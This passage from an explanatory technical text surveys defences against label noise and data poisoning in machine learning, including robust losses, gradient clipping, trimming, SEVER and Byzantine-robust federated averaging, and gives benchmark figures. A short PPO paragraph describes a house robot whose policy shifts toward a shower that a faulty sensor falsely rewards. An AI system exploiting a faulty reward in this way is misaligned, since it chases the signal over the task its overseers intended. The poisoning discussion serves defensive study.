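With ten classes and τ = 1, these limits are 0.80 and 4.21. The upper limit caps the loss from a wrong label. The lower limit is a drawback because it prevents the model from giving any class a probability above 45%, even when that class is plainly right. A smaller τ gives more protection against wrong labels but makes the model harder to train.

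### Results by kind of error

Wei, Zhuang and colleagues tested these losses on uniform, one-directional, image-dependent and human label errors. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test labels. Half of the labels are wrong in the uniform case, and the nominal error rate is 40% in the one-directional and image-dependent cases.

| Data and errors | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with LogitClip |
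|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70.9 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one-directional | 78.3 | 79.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 68.3 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, human | 72.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 47.1 | 9.1 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one-directional | 47.7 | 40.4 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 52.5 | 27.5 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 55.7 | 49.5 | 58.6 |

The evidence is strongest for uniform errors. In the 2026 trials by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, with 40% of labels flipped, α-MAE scored 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.7% and 47.8% for cross-entropy. The protection reduces accuracy somewhat when the labels are right. On clean CIFAR-100, α-MAE scored 74.0% and cross-entropy 77.3%.

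The 9.1% accuracy of generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 is unusually low. Zhang and Sabuncu measured 53.2% with the same q and a higher rate of uniform label errors. They used a smaller learning rate, among other differences, so the training set-up probably contributed to the low accuracy along with the loss.

Robust losses have more trouble with one-directional label errors. On CIFAR-10, the standard test relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats, each with a probability of 40%. The other five classes stay clean, so only about a fifth of all labels are wrong, but generalized cross-entropy still hardly helps. In four trials of this test between 2018 and 2026, it scored from 3.4 points below cross-entropy to 1 point above it.

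The reason is that the wrong labels agree with one another. When 40% of labels flip uniformly among ten classes, 60% of bird pictures are still labelled "bird", and each wrong label appears on only about 4%. When every mislabelled bird is called an "airplane", that label appears on 40% of bird pictures. The network soon learns to assign "airplane" a substantial probability for these pictures, so a loss that only reduces the influence of improbable labels no longer limits the error. Zhang and Sabuncu suspected something similar when their loss brought no improvement.

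Newer losses do better, but not reliably. In the trials by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the best loss on this CIFAR-10 test scored 78.6%, about 3 points above cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of each class's labels flipped to the next class, cross-entropy scored highest at 45.5%, and α-MAE scored 42.0%. But when they kept the learning rate constant for most of the training instead of lowering it gradually, α-MAE reached 65.0% and cross-entropy 49.1%. Here, changing the schedule affected the score more than the choice of loss did under the original schedule.

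LogitClip also looks less effective in a later test. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* reports that adding LogitClip to cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 58.1% to 70.0% with 40% uniform errors, but made almost no difference with 80% uniform errors or 40% one-directional errors. The 9-point gain on one-directional errors in the original trials may therefore depend on the network or the tuning.

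The table shows large gains on image-dependent errors, at 18 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 and about 14 for LogitClip on CIFAR-100. These errors were artificial, based on another network's mistakes. The gains on human errors were smaller, at about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100 for LogitClip.

Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments also show how much a trainer could gain by knowing how often each class is mislabeled as another. They compared their loss with *forward correction*, which multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by a table of these flip rates before comparing the result with the given labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% one-directional errors, forward correction with the true table scored 70.8%, while generalized cross-entropy scored 47.2% and plain cross-entropy 42.7%. With a table estimated from the noisy data, forward correction scored only 34.4%.

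## Gradient clipping: limiting the step

Gradient clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, whether a large error or an extreme input made it long. If g is the gradient and ‖g‖ its length, the clipped gradient is

g if ‖g‖ ≤ τ

(τ/‖g‖) × g if ‖g‖ > τ

where τ is a threshold that the trainer chooses. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it at τ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way.

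Clipping fixes the house-price example, in which one house with its size entered as 2,000 instead of 2 ruined the fit under both absolute and Huber loss. Suppose the trainer uses squared error and clips each house's gradient at 10. The mistyped house then pulls the slope down with a strength of 10. Once the slope has fallen by 2.5 cents per square foot, the hundred correct houses pull it back up at least as hard, so it stays very close to the true $200 per square foot.

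### Clipping each example or the batch average

Most training programs compute each update by averaging the gradients of a *batch* of examples. A trainer can clip each example's gradient before averaging, or average first and clip the result. Trainers usually clip the average, which takes less computation because the program doesn't have to compute the separate gradients. But this protects much less against bad data, since one bad example can still determine the direction of the average.

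Suppose the estimate in the ten-supplier example is 11, and a batch contains nine reports of 10 and one mistyped report of 1,000. The nine good reports have gradients of 1 and the bad one has a gradient of −989, so the average is −98. Clipping the average to a magnitude of 2 gives −2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 11.2, away from the truth. Clipping each gradient to the same limit before averaging gives (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7, and the estimate falls to 10.93.

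The difference persists over a long run. With five mistyped reports among the hundred, clipping each gradient at 2 is the same as using Huber loss with δ = 2, so the estimate settles near 10.11, as before. If the trainer instead clips the average of random batches of ten, about 42% of batches contain a mistyped report, and each of these pushes the estimate up by 0.2. The other batches pull it back down, and the two effects balance at around 11.4. If each batch contains all hundred reports, clipping the average does not protect the estimate. The average gradient is zero only at the mean, 59.5, so the estimate still ends up there, in a few hundred small steps instead of a few dozen large ones.

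### Why clipping is standard

Trainers clip gradients mostly to keep training stable, because a long step can overshoot to a point where the loss is higher. Suppose the house-price line predicts $50,000 too little for a house of 5,000 square feet. With sizes and prices in thousands, the gradient has length 50 × 5 = 250. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the slope by 25 and the prediction by $125,000, so the prediction is now $75,000 too high. The next step overshoots by even more. If the trainer clips the gradient to length 10, the first step raises the prediction by only $5,000.

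*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) traces gradient clipping to recurrent neural networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly along a sequence. The gradients in these networks can grow with each repetition until a single update ruins the model.

Clipping also helps when correct data occasionally produce very large gradients. A few of these can dominate an average, and if they are extreme enough, the gradient's variance is infinite. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) cites several proofs that clipped training still works under such conditions. Clipping does introduce some bias, because it also shortens the gradients of correct but unusual examples, including those from rare groups.

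Clipping can help a lot even when nobody has corrupted the data. In *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping*, You and Liu (2025) compared training with no clipping to training with the common threshold of 1. Clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to 88.3%. On a language-modelling task, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 41.2 to 35.5. They suggest this threshold is popular because about 80% of gradients are usually shorter than 1 and 98% are shorter than 2.

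### Why clipping does not prevent harm from wrong labels

A model can train stably and still fit wrong labels. Menon and colleagues asked whether clipping also protects against them, and showed that, in a simple case, clipping amounts to changing the loss function.

Their case is a two-class linear classifier that trains on one example at a time. If the model gives an example's label probability p, the cross-entropy gradient has length (1 − p) × ‖x‖, where 1 − p is the pull on the score and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Clipping the gradient at length τ therefore caps the pull at τ/‖x‖. With τ = 0.5 and an input of length 2, the cap is 0.25, so clipping affects every example whose label has a probability below 75%.

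This is equivalent to training with a loss that follows cross-entropy until its slope reaches the cap and then continues as a straight line. If all inputs have the same length, the cap is the same for every example. Menon and colleagues call this a *Huberised* loss, because Huber loss also replaces the steep part of a curve with a straight line.

Where the loss is a straight line, its gradient doesn't shrink to zero, however far away the example is. In the case above, a label with a probability of 1% has a gradient of the same size with respect to the score as one with a probability of 70%. The cap also changes less than it would under squared error, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score never exceeds 1 in size.

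Menon and colleagues prove that this can be disastrous. For any clipping threshold, and for a broad class of convex losses that includes two-class cross-entropy, there is a set of data that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which uniform label flips reduce the best linear classifier to random guessing. The proof uses a construction by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio from 2010. In the version that Menon and colleagues tested, the positive examples lie around three points, and the negative examples around their mirror images:

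| Positive point | Share of all examples, with its mirror image |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% |
| (1/24, 5/24) | 25% |
| (1/24, −1/24) | 50% |

The sign of the first coordinate always gives the right class. But to classify the points near the centre with confidence, the model needs a large weight on that coordinate, which gives (1, 0) an extreme score. Every copy of (1, 0) with a flipped label then has a very large loss, so training keeps the weight small and relies on the second coordinate instead. On that coordinate, (1/24, 5/24) has more influence than (1/24, −1/24) because it lies five times as far out, even though it is half as common. The line tilts towards it, which puts (1/24, −1/24) and its mirror image on the wrong side. These make up half the data, so accuracy is 50%.

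The theorem describes a worst case for a linear model. Menon and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe with real data and with neural networks. They also point out that clipping a batch's average gradient is not equivalent to any fixed change of loss, because how much it shrinks one example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch.

### The partially Huberised loss

Their remedy is to clip a different part of the gradient. Cross-entropy, −log p, has a slope of 1/p with respect to the probability, and this is the part that grows without limit. Capping it at τ gives the *partially Huberised* loss:

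−log p if p > 1/τ

log τ + 1 − τp if p ≤ 1/τ

The softmax is unchanged and flattens out when p is close to zero, so when p is below the threshold, the pull on the score is τp(1 − p), which shrinks as the label becomes less probable. With τ = 10, the pull is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.099 at p = 0.01, where cross-entropy gives 0.99. Flipped copies of (1, 0) therefore have little effect, and the model can put a large weight on the first coordinate.

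The theoretical guarantee is weaker than for a symmetric loss. Under uniform label flips, the best classifier on clean data is only guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the best on noisy data.

### Results and reproduction

Menon and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels in the three-point data and found that the partially Huberised loss often classified almost perfectly, while the other two losses did badly. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, could not reproduce this result exactly at 45%. They saw the same pattern clearly at 20%, where the partially Huberised loss classified perfectly and the other two were 50% accurate. They also found that the original paper had misreported its thresholds, including a threshold of 1 for the Huberised loss, which would have left cross-entropy unchanged.

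Both groups then trained neural networks on images with uniformly flipped labels. The clipping was the standard kind, applied to the batch-average gradient with a low threshold of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test labels.

| Data and labels flipped | Trial | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with clipping | Partially Huberised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | original | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
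| CIFAR-10, none | reproduction | 95.8 | 89.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | original | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | reproduction | 44.0 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100, none | original | 66.6 | 28.8 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100, none | reproduction | 75.4 | 23.5 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | original | 11.4 | 9.0 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | reproduction | 26.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

The reproduction supports the partially Huberised loss on CIFAR-10, but ordinary clipping performed much better there than in the original. With 60% of labels flipped, clipping raised accuracy by 24 points. On CIFAR-100, the same threshold lowered accuracy by 52 points with clean labels and by 14 with noisy ones. A likely explanation is that a threshold of 0.1 makes most steps very short, which slows all learning. Slower learning helps when the network would otherwise have had time to memorise wrong labels, but hurts when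 it has not yet learned the right ones.

The partially Huberised loss is also sensitive to its threshold. On CIFAR-100, τ = 10 did worse than cross-entropy at every noise level in the reproduction. When Mizrahi and colleagues raised τ to 50, the loss matched cross-entropy on clean labels. It beat cross-entropy by about 3 points with 40% of labels flipped, but by almost nothing with 60% flipped.

### Adjusting the threshold to the losses

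A threshold that suits the start of training may not suit the end, because gradients change as the model learns. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, therefore reset the threshold of the partially Huberised loss at every step. Their method has three stages:

1. It fits two overlapping bell curves to recent cross-entropy losses, and treats the curve with the lower average as the correctly labelled examples.
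2. For a given τ, it estimates the average clipped slope, with respect to p, in each group.
3. It searches for the lowest τ at which the average for the "wrong" group is still at least a set multiple of the average for the "right" group.

Suppose the model typically gives correct labels a probability of 0.5 and wrong ones 0.01. The slopes are 2 and 100, a ratio of 50. If the trainer sets the ratio at 3, the method sets τ to 6, because 6/2 = 3. A ratio of 1 would give the wrong group even less influence, but it would require a τ so low that the loss becomes equivalent to absolute error, which makes training slow.

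The table compares cross-entropy with a fixed threshold and with this method, again in percent on clean test labels.

| Data and errors | Cross-entropy | Fixed threshold | Optimized threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 50% | 51.6 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 80% | 36.0 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one-directional | 76.2 | 59.0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 60.4 | 44.2 | 78.3 |
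| CIFAR-10, human | 64.4 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100, one-directional | 45.3 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 48.8 | 20.2 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 54.6 | 34.7 | 59.9 |

Adjusting the threshold helps most in the cases where a fixed threshold performs worst. With one-directional errors, it improves on cross-entropy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100. The method assumes that wrong labels have higher losses, which stops being true once a network has learned a consistent error. On 50 classes of WebVision, a set of web-search images with naturally occurring errors, it raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.3%.

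Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from label errors, but it is loose. With ten classes and half the labels flipped uniformly, the limit is 2.25 × log τ, while the loss cannot exceed 1 + log τ. For any τ above about 2.2, the limit is therefore higher than the largest possible harm.

### Adjusting the threshold to gradient lengths

Merad and Gaïffas's *quantile clipping* keeps a list of recent gradient lengths and uses a chosen quantile of that list as the threshold for clipping each new gradient. At the 0.2 quantile, the method shortens the roughly 80% of gradients that are longer than the threshold. They found quantiles between 0.1 and 0.2 best for simple convex problems, but used 0.9 for a small neural network with 2% of its data corrupted.

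For strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution, the final error has a proven bound. If the share of corrupted examples is small enough and gradients from uncorrupted examples have finite variance, the bound is proportional to the square root of that share. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% therefore halves the bound. Collecting more data with the same share of corruption does not reduce it.

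Their experiments included corrupted inputs and labels, some of them generated from a false set of parameters. In linear regression, the corrupted inputs caused Huber's estimator to fail. Fixed and quantile clipping both came close to the true parameters, and quantile clipping did so faster. In logistic regression, where some labels were flipped or followed the false parameters, no method came close to the true parameters.

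SPAMP, a method by You and Liu, uses a moving average instead of a quantile and keeps a separate threshold for each layer. It raises the size of each gradient component to a power between 0.7 and 1, which compresses large components, and then clips the result. It scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 2 points above fixed clipping, although another comparison in their paper gives 91.3%. They also report that accuracy stayed high with up to 40% of labels randomly corrupted, while other methods declined sharply beyond 20%.

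A moving average is vulnerable to outliers, like any mean. Before clipping a gradient, SPAMP multiplies the old threshold by 0.99 and adds 0.01 times the gradient's length. If the threshold is 1 and a gradient of length 1,000 arrives, the threshold rises to about 11, so the bad gradient has about eleven times the influence it would have had at the old threshold. Under quantile clipping, one extreme gradient moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking of gradient lengths.

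### Clipping with added noise

Differentially private training was designed to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the result. Clipping limits how much one example can change an update, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping therefore also limits the effect of a bad example on an update.

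A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use this in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to bound the harm from poisoning. If an attacker changes k examples to make the model fail on certain inputs, the model's expected error on those inputs can rise to at most e^(kε) times its original value.

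With ε = 0.1 and an original error of 2%, one bad example can raise the error to at most 2.2%, ten to 5.4% and thirty to 40%. With forty or more, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. With ε = 1, the guarantee is gone after four bad examples. A trainer can lower ε by adding more noise, but this also makes it harder to learn from good examples.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants a particular model. If the attacker measures success by the trained model's distance from the target, k changes can reduce the expected distance to no less than e^(−kε) times its original value. Halving it at ε = 0.1 takes at least seven changes. DP-SGD usually satisfies a weaker definition of differential privacy, which adds a small probability δ to the limit on each outcome. Under that definition, the theorem no longer rules out an attacker reducing the distance to zero by changing enough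 examples. Ma and colleagues' attacks on private learners succeeded once they could change enough examples, though they needed more than the theory requires.

These guarantees hold whether the k examples look ordinary or extreme, which a threshold on gradient length cannot ensure by itself. But they depend on the number of examples rather than the number of sources, so a supplier who sends a thousand reports with the same bias is far outside the range that any useful ε covers.

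In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD as a practical defence, including at settings too weak to protect privacy. They first compared gradients from clean and poisoned examples. In one test, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned pictures produced longer gradients than the clean ones, especially when the model had already learned the clean data.

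DP-SGD halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen image. Against attacks with several poisoned examples, it only forced the attacker to add more of them. It did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic. Clipping is less effective against an attacker who can add many examples with short gradients.

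### Clipping in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, trains a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. PPO collects a batch of actions with the current policy, then takes several training steps on that batch. It clips changes in the action probabilities rather than the gradient, which discourages the policy from moving too far from the one that collected the data.

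For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be the *advantage*, an estimate of how much more reward the action earned than expected. PPO maximises the average of

the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is r, limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Here ε is a small number such as 0.2 and has nothing to do with privacy. If A is positive, the objective stops rising once r exceeds 1.2, so the action has no further pull. If A is negative, the pull stops once r falls below 0.8. The limit is not strict, because steps based on other actions can carry r further. On the first step after each collection, r is 1 for every action, so clipping has no effect at all.

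The reward enters this formula only through A, and the formula includes no check on whether the reward is correct. Suppose Everitt and colleagues' house robot chooses the shower 10% of the time, and its faulty sensor gives the maximum reward there. In the first round, clipping removes the incentive to go beyond 12%. The robot then collects new data with its updated policy. The sensor gives the same false reward, and the next limit is 14.4%. If each round reaches its limit, the robot chooses the shower 89% of the time after twelve rounds.

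## Trimming and reweighting examples by how they fit

Robust losses and gradient clipping reduce the influence of an example that fits badly. Trimming removes the example, while softer versions, such as the reweighting method of Talak and colleagues, only reduce its weight. Most of these methods require the trainer to guess what share of the data is bad.

### The trimmed mean

To compute a trimmed mean, the trainer sorts the values, drops a share β from each end and averages the rest. In the ten-supplier example with five reports of 1,000, β = 10% drops the ten highest reports, including all five bad ones, and the ten lowest. The remaining 80 average about 10.09, slightly above 10 because trimming removed ten honest reports from the bottom but only five from the top.

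With β = 4%, one report of 1,000 is left in and raises the average to about 21. The trimmed mean is safe only while the share of bad values is no larger than β. Setting β too high adds little error here, since with a hundred honest reports and β = 10% the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.103, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary mean.

### Least trimmed squares

When a model has inputs, the trainer can't trim examples just by sorting the reported values, because a high price may be right for a large house. *Least trimmed squares*, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, minimizes the total squared error over both the parameters and the choice of which h examples to keep.

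Trimming handles the mistyped house size, which absolute and Huber loss could not. If the trainer sets h = 100 for the 101 houses, leaving out the mistyped one gives a total error of zero at $200 per square foot, and every other choice gives a larger error.

The search is difficult because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 examples from 100. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys exact solvers, including recent attempts to make them work on larger problems. Trainers of neural networks rely on approximations.

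### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between the two halves of the problem:

1. Fit the model to all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
3. Refit the model to those examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, choosing from the full data each time.

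They prove a guarantee for linear regression when some outputs are wrong, even arbitrarily so. If the share of correct examples exceeds a certain constant and α is smaller than that share, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to a remainder that depends on the random error in the correct examples. Collecting more data does not remove this remainder.

A second theorem covers data that mix several groups, each with its own line. The method converges to one group's line if that group makes up more than a fraction α of the data and training starts close enough to that line. The starting point can therefore determine which group the method keeps.

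Neither theorem covers wrong inputs, and the mistyped house shows why. A least-squares fit to all 101 houses gives a slope of about 22 cents per square foot. At that slope, the error on the mistyped house is roughly $40,000, while the errors on the correct houses average nearly $400,000. Step 2 therefore keeps the mistyped house and discards correct ones, so this approximation to least trimmed squares never finds the right line, although exact least trimmed squares would.

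With wrong labels, the method works much better. Shen and Sanghavi corrupted CIFAR-10 labels either at random or systematically. In the systematic case, all mislabeled images in a class received the same wrong label. They set α five percentage points below the true share of correct labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Errors | Correct labels | No trimming | Iterative trimming | Training on correct labels only |
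|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| Random | 70% | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Random | 90% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Systematic | 90% | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |

The gains on systematic errors are far larger than robust losses usually achieve on one-directional errors. One reason may be that the early rounds stop before the network has learned the errors and each round restarts from new random parameters, whereas a robust loss acts within a single run.

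Early stopping also mattered when Shen and Sanghavi tested trimming on poisoned images. They added images with a small watermark and a false label to the training data, and a normally trained network then gave the attacker's label to over 96% of watermarked test images. Trimming 2% of the data with early stopping reduced that figure to about 1%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy, but the defence performed poorly without early stopping.

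### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks that choose examples for each other. The networks start from different random parameters. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss under its own parameters, and the other network updates on that selection. The share of examples they drop rises from zero to τ, the assumed share of wrong labels, over the first ten passes through the data.

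The method starts gradually because networks tend to learn patterns common to many examples before they memorise individual wrong labels. It uses a second network because a network choosing its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. If the network wrongly accepts an example's label, training on that example lowers the example's loss, so the network is more likely to choose it again. Two networks with different starting points make somewhat different mistakes.

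Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, and their main experiments set τ to the true share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 45% of each class's labels flipped to one other class, co-teaching reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training and 58.1% for a single network that chooses its own examples. On CIFAR-100 with the same kind of error, it reached only 34.8%, about 3 points above ordinary training.

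Some theory now supports low-loss selection. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, at some point early in training every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2. In a two-class model, the loss is log 2 when the label has a probability of one half, so at that point the model's predictions match the correct labels and differ from the wrong ones.

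In practice, loss separates correct labels from wrong ones less cleanly, and the separation fades as training continues. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested low-loss selection on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong in ways that depended on the image. At one threshold, selection found 41% of the correct examples after 10 passes through the data but 18% after 60. Counting how often the model had contradicted each label during training worked better.

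### When the assumed share is wrong

Han and colleagues also varied τ on MNIST. The columns show the assumed share divided by the true share, and the entries are accuracy in percent.

| Wrong labels | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional, 45% | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |
| Uniform, 50% | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| Uniform, 20% | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

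Underestimating the share of wrong labels leaves some of them in the training set. Overestimating it by a quarter gives higher accuracy than using the true value in all three rows, probably because the ranking by loss is imperfect and the extra trimming removes wrong labels whose loss falls just below the cutoff. But at 1.5 times the true share, accuracy collapses in the two noisier cases.

Han and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of training data. This seems doubtful, because dropping 75% of MNIST still leaves 15,000 images for each pass, and Shen and Sanghavi's network reached 91% with about 900 correctly labelled ones. The scores of 79.4% and 69.5% are also close to what a nearly perfect classifier would get if it never recognised two or three of the ten digits, so heavy trimming may have removed those digits entirely.

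With little data, overtrimming hurts accuracy much sooner. Shen and Sanghavi used 3,000 MNIST images with 30% of the labels correct. Keeping 25% of the images gave 84.5% accuracy, 20% gave 80.4%, and 15% gave 68.0%, which is 13 points worse than no trimming. With 90% of the labels correct, keeping only 75% of the images lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Even a correct overall share can be wrong for a particular batch. If 20% of all labels are wrong, a batch of 128 has about 26 wrong labels on average, but anything from 17 to 35 is common. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) lists this variation and the difficulty of estimating the overall share among the weaknesses of low-loss selection. Ranking the whole training set avoids the variation between batches, but each ranking takes an extra pass through the data.

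### SEVER: finding groups of bad examples

An attacker can plant many examples that each look ordinary but all pull in the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, designed a method to find such groups:

1. Fit the model and compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters.
2. Centre the gradients by subtracting their average from each one.
3. Find the direction in which the centred gradients spread most. (This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.)
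4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, refit and repeat.

Suppose a model has 400 parameters and 100,000 training examples, a tenth of them planted. After fitting, the gradients average zero. Along one direction, the planted gradients average 4.5 and the good ones −0.5, so the two groups cancel and the model stays at the wrong parameter values. The gradients vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, and they vary by the same amount in every other direction.

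A typical good gradient then has length 20.0 and a typical planted one 20.5. Lengths within each group vary by about 0.7, so no threshold on length separates them. But the variance along the shared direction is 3.25, while chance alone would hardly raise it above 1.1 in any other direction. Once SEVER has found the shared direction, the planted examples have an average score of 21 and the good ones 1.25. SEVER can find it only because thousands of examples share it. Any single gradient has a length of about 20 in some direction, so looking at one example at a time gives no reason to suspect this direction.

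SEVER's guarantee assumes that at most a fraction ε of the examples are bad and that the good gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. With a probability of at least 90%, SEVER then ends at parameters where the length of the true average gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from imperfect fitting. This limit does not grow with the number of parameters, whereas most simpler methods get worse as models get larger.

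Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with filters that remove examples with large losses, long gradients or extreme inputs. On emails with 1% planted examples, classifiers trained with SEVER misclassified at most 7.3% of test emails under any attack. The worst results for the other filters ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%, and the error without planted examples was 3%. On a task of predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 10% planted examples, the squared error was 1.42 with SEVER, between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other filters, and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter on attacks designed to fool them, because they removed mainly good examples.

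The procedure has to be repeated. With 3% planted emails, the error reached 13.5% after two rounds, because the model's predictions matched the labels on some planted emails, which therefore had zero gradients. These emails could be detected only after the first group of planted emails had been removed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the attacks that had caused trouble.

These experiments chose how many examples to remove using the true share of planted examples, which a trainer would have to guess. SEVER also assumes that the gradients of good examples don't spread widely in any one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions of large spread. A group of correct but unusual examples could create such a direction, and SEVER would then remove those examples too.

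### Averaging gradients from many machines

In *federated learning*, the data stay on many machines, such as phones or hospital computers. Each machine computes an average gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients into one update. Researchers call a machine *Byzantine* if it may send anything, because of a fault or an attack.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replace the server's ordinary average with a median or a trimmed mean, which the server computes separately for each parameter. Suppose there are m machines with n examples each, and a share α of the machines is bad. For strongly convex problems, and if β is at least α but not much larger, the error with the trimmed mean is at most proportional to

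α/√n + 1/√(nm)

apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either term. The first is the harm from bad machines, which can hide among the honest averages. As each machine collects more data, the honest averages move closer together and leave less room to hide. Quadrupling the data on every machine halves both terms, while quadrupling the number of machines halves only the second.

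The median can be used without assuming what share of the machines are bad, as long as that share is safely below half, but its error has an extra term proportional to 1/n. The trimmed mean loses its guarantee if β is below α, and its error limit grows if β is too high.

In the main experiment, the bad machines replaced each MNIST label y with 9 − y and otherwise followed the procedure, so their gradients were not extreme. With two bad machines out of 40, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under ordinary averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. A neural network scored 94.3% with no bad machines. With one bad machine out of ten, it scored 77.3% with ordinary averaging, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean.

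These two methods treat each parameter separately, which is a weakness in large models. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), their error grows with the square root of the number of parameters if the only assumption is that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction. Methods such as SEVER, which look for directions of unusual spread, avoid this growth. With 10,000 parameters, the difference is a factor of about 100.

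The share of bad machines can also vary from round to round, since servers often contact only a sample of them. If 30 of 100 machines are bad and the server picks ten at random each round, about 4% of rounds have a bad majority, and at least one such round is almost certain over a hundred rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that in such a round, a server cannot reliably tell good from bad using only that round's messages.

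A more serious problem arises when machines that send correct gradients have different data. Suppose some quantity averages 10 in adults and 14 in children, and seven hospitals treat adults while three treat children. If the hospitals are equally large, the overall mean is 11.2, but a model trained on the median gradient settles close to 10, so the children's data have little effect on it.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) finds that the standard robust averages rely heavily on honest machines having similar data. Differences between honest machines also make attackers' updates harder to distinguish from honest ones, according to *ProDiGy* (2025). Part of this problem is unavoidable. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two learning problems that have different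 solutions but for which a robust average can give the same result, so a method that uses only that average cannot solve both.

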